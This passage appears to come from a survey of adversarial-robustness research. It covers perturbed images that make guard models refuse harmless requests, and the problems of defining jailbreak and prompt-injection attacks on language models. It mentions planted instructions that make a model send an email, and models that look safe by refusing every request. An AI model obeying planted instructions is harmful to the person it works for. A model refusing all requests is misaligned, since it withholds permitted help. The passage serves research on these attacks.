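This attacker must limit the noise, but has no reason to look for the smallest noise that works. Any amount that voters will overlook is acceptable, and stronger noise should be more likely to survive printing. A perturbation that only just crosses the decision boundary on screen could easily fall back across it on paper. The study therefore used attacks that search for the most damaging perturbation within a fixed limit on its size.

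### Images that users pass on

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on guard models, which screen the pictures and text sent to an AI system and block anything unsafe. The attacker slightly alters harmless pictures so that a guard model wrongly rejects them, then posts them online. Unsuspecting people download the pictures and use them in honest requests, which the service refuses. The attacker might be a competitor who wants users to lose trust in the service. Visible tampering could stop people from sharing the pictures.

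The researchers had full access to four guard models. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, their attack succeeded 70% to 81% of the time in tests with realistic requests, depending on the model and the set of pictures. Pictures made for one guard model fooled another less than 4% of the time. Shi and colleagues say this would suit a competitor, whose own guard model would be unaffected, but it also means the attacker has to know which model the service uses.

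Shi and colleagues describe the altered pictures as visually indistinguishable from the originals, citing example pictures and an average LPIPS score of 0.21 at the smaller budget. That score is about three times the average that Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured at the same L∞ budget, and some of the changes in their study were already perceptible. The two studies used different pictures, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but they give some reason to think people might notice the changes.

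Guard models of this kind already exist, so this scenario is less hypothetical than the ballot attack. But the altered picture does not need to be indistinguishable from the original here either. The people who share it have usually never seen the original, and the attacker can choose which picture to alter. In Gilmer and colleagues' classification, this is a non-suspicious input. A norm limit is a convenient way to keep an altered picture looking ordinary, but a picture made from scratch would work just as well if it looked ordinary.

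The smallest possible change would again be a poor choice. Raising the budget to 16/255 increased the success rate for every guard model. Websites also often process uploaded pictures, and in one test, JPEG compression reduced the success rate from 78% to 71%, while smoothing reduced it to 61%. Such processing would probably reduce the success rate more for an attacker who stopped at the decision boundary.

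### Language models

For language models, even a limit on the size of the change is hard to justify. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that attacks on these models are harder to define, carry out systematically and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers.

The right answer for an image depends on the image, so researchers limit how far an attacker can change it. But a safety rule for a language model often applies to every input. If a model should never give instructions for building a bomb, any prompt that produces them is a successful attack, whether or not it resembles a harmless prompt. An attacker who writes the prompt has no original text to stay close to, and researchers have no agreed norm for measuring the size of a change to text.

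Rando and colleagues write that researchers have no equivalent of the 8/255 budget for comparing attacks and defences on language models. They add that gradient searches are less effective because text cannot change by tiny amounts and the number of possible prompts is practically unlimited. Automatic attacks were better than people at finding the worst cases for image classifiers, but Rando and colleagues report that human experts still found the strongest attacks on language models. Withstanding an automatic search is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

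Judging success is harder too. A computer can check whether an image has the wrong label, but "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often use another language model to judge the output. Many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is harmless. A defence that filters outputs much as the judge does can score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful outputs the judge misses. A model can also appear safe by refusing every request, so testers have to measure whether it is still useful. Companies also change their models without announcing it, which makes results hard to reproduce.

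Some of these problems have causes other than dropping the limit on size. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material that a model reads while working for another person. The planted text can be anything, but the attacker's goal is often concrete, such as making the model send an email. A tester can then judge success without a norm, by checking whether the model sent it. The tester still cannot search every possible text, so the worst case remains unknown.

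Rando and colleagues also consider the view that researchers have moved on from toy problems to real ones. Researchers could have set artificial limits for text, such as a fixed-length addition to a prompt, but mostly chose to study attackers without them. This is close to what Gilmer and colleagues asked for in 2018. Rando and colleagues agree that an attack on a real system is worth demonstrating when the potential harm is clear, even if nobody can measure it precisely. They also accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack, but see little improvement against the worst attacks. For research aimed at scientific understanding, they recommend narrow, formal problems on which researchers can measure progress, such as the norm-bounded one, which they note is still largely unsolved after a decade of work.
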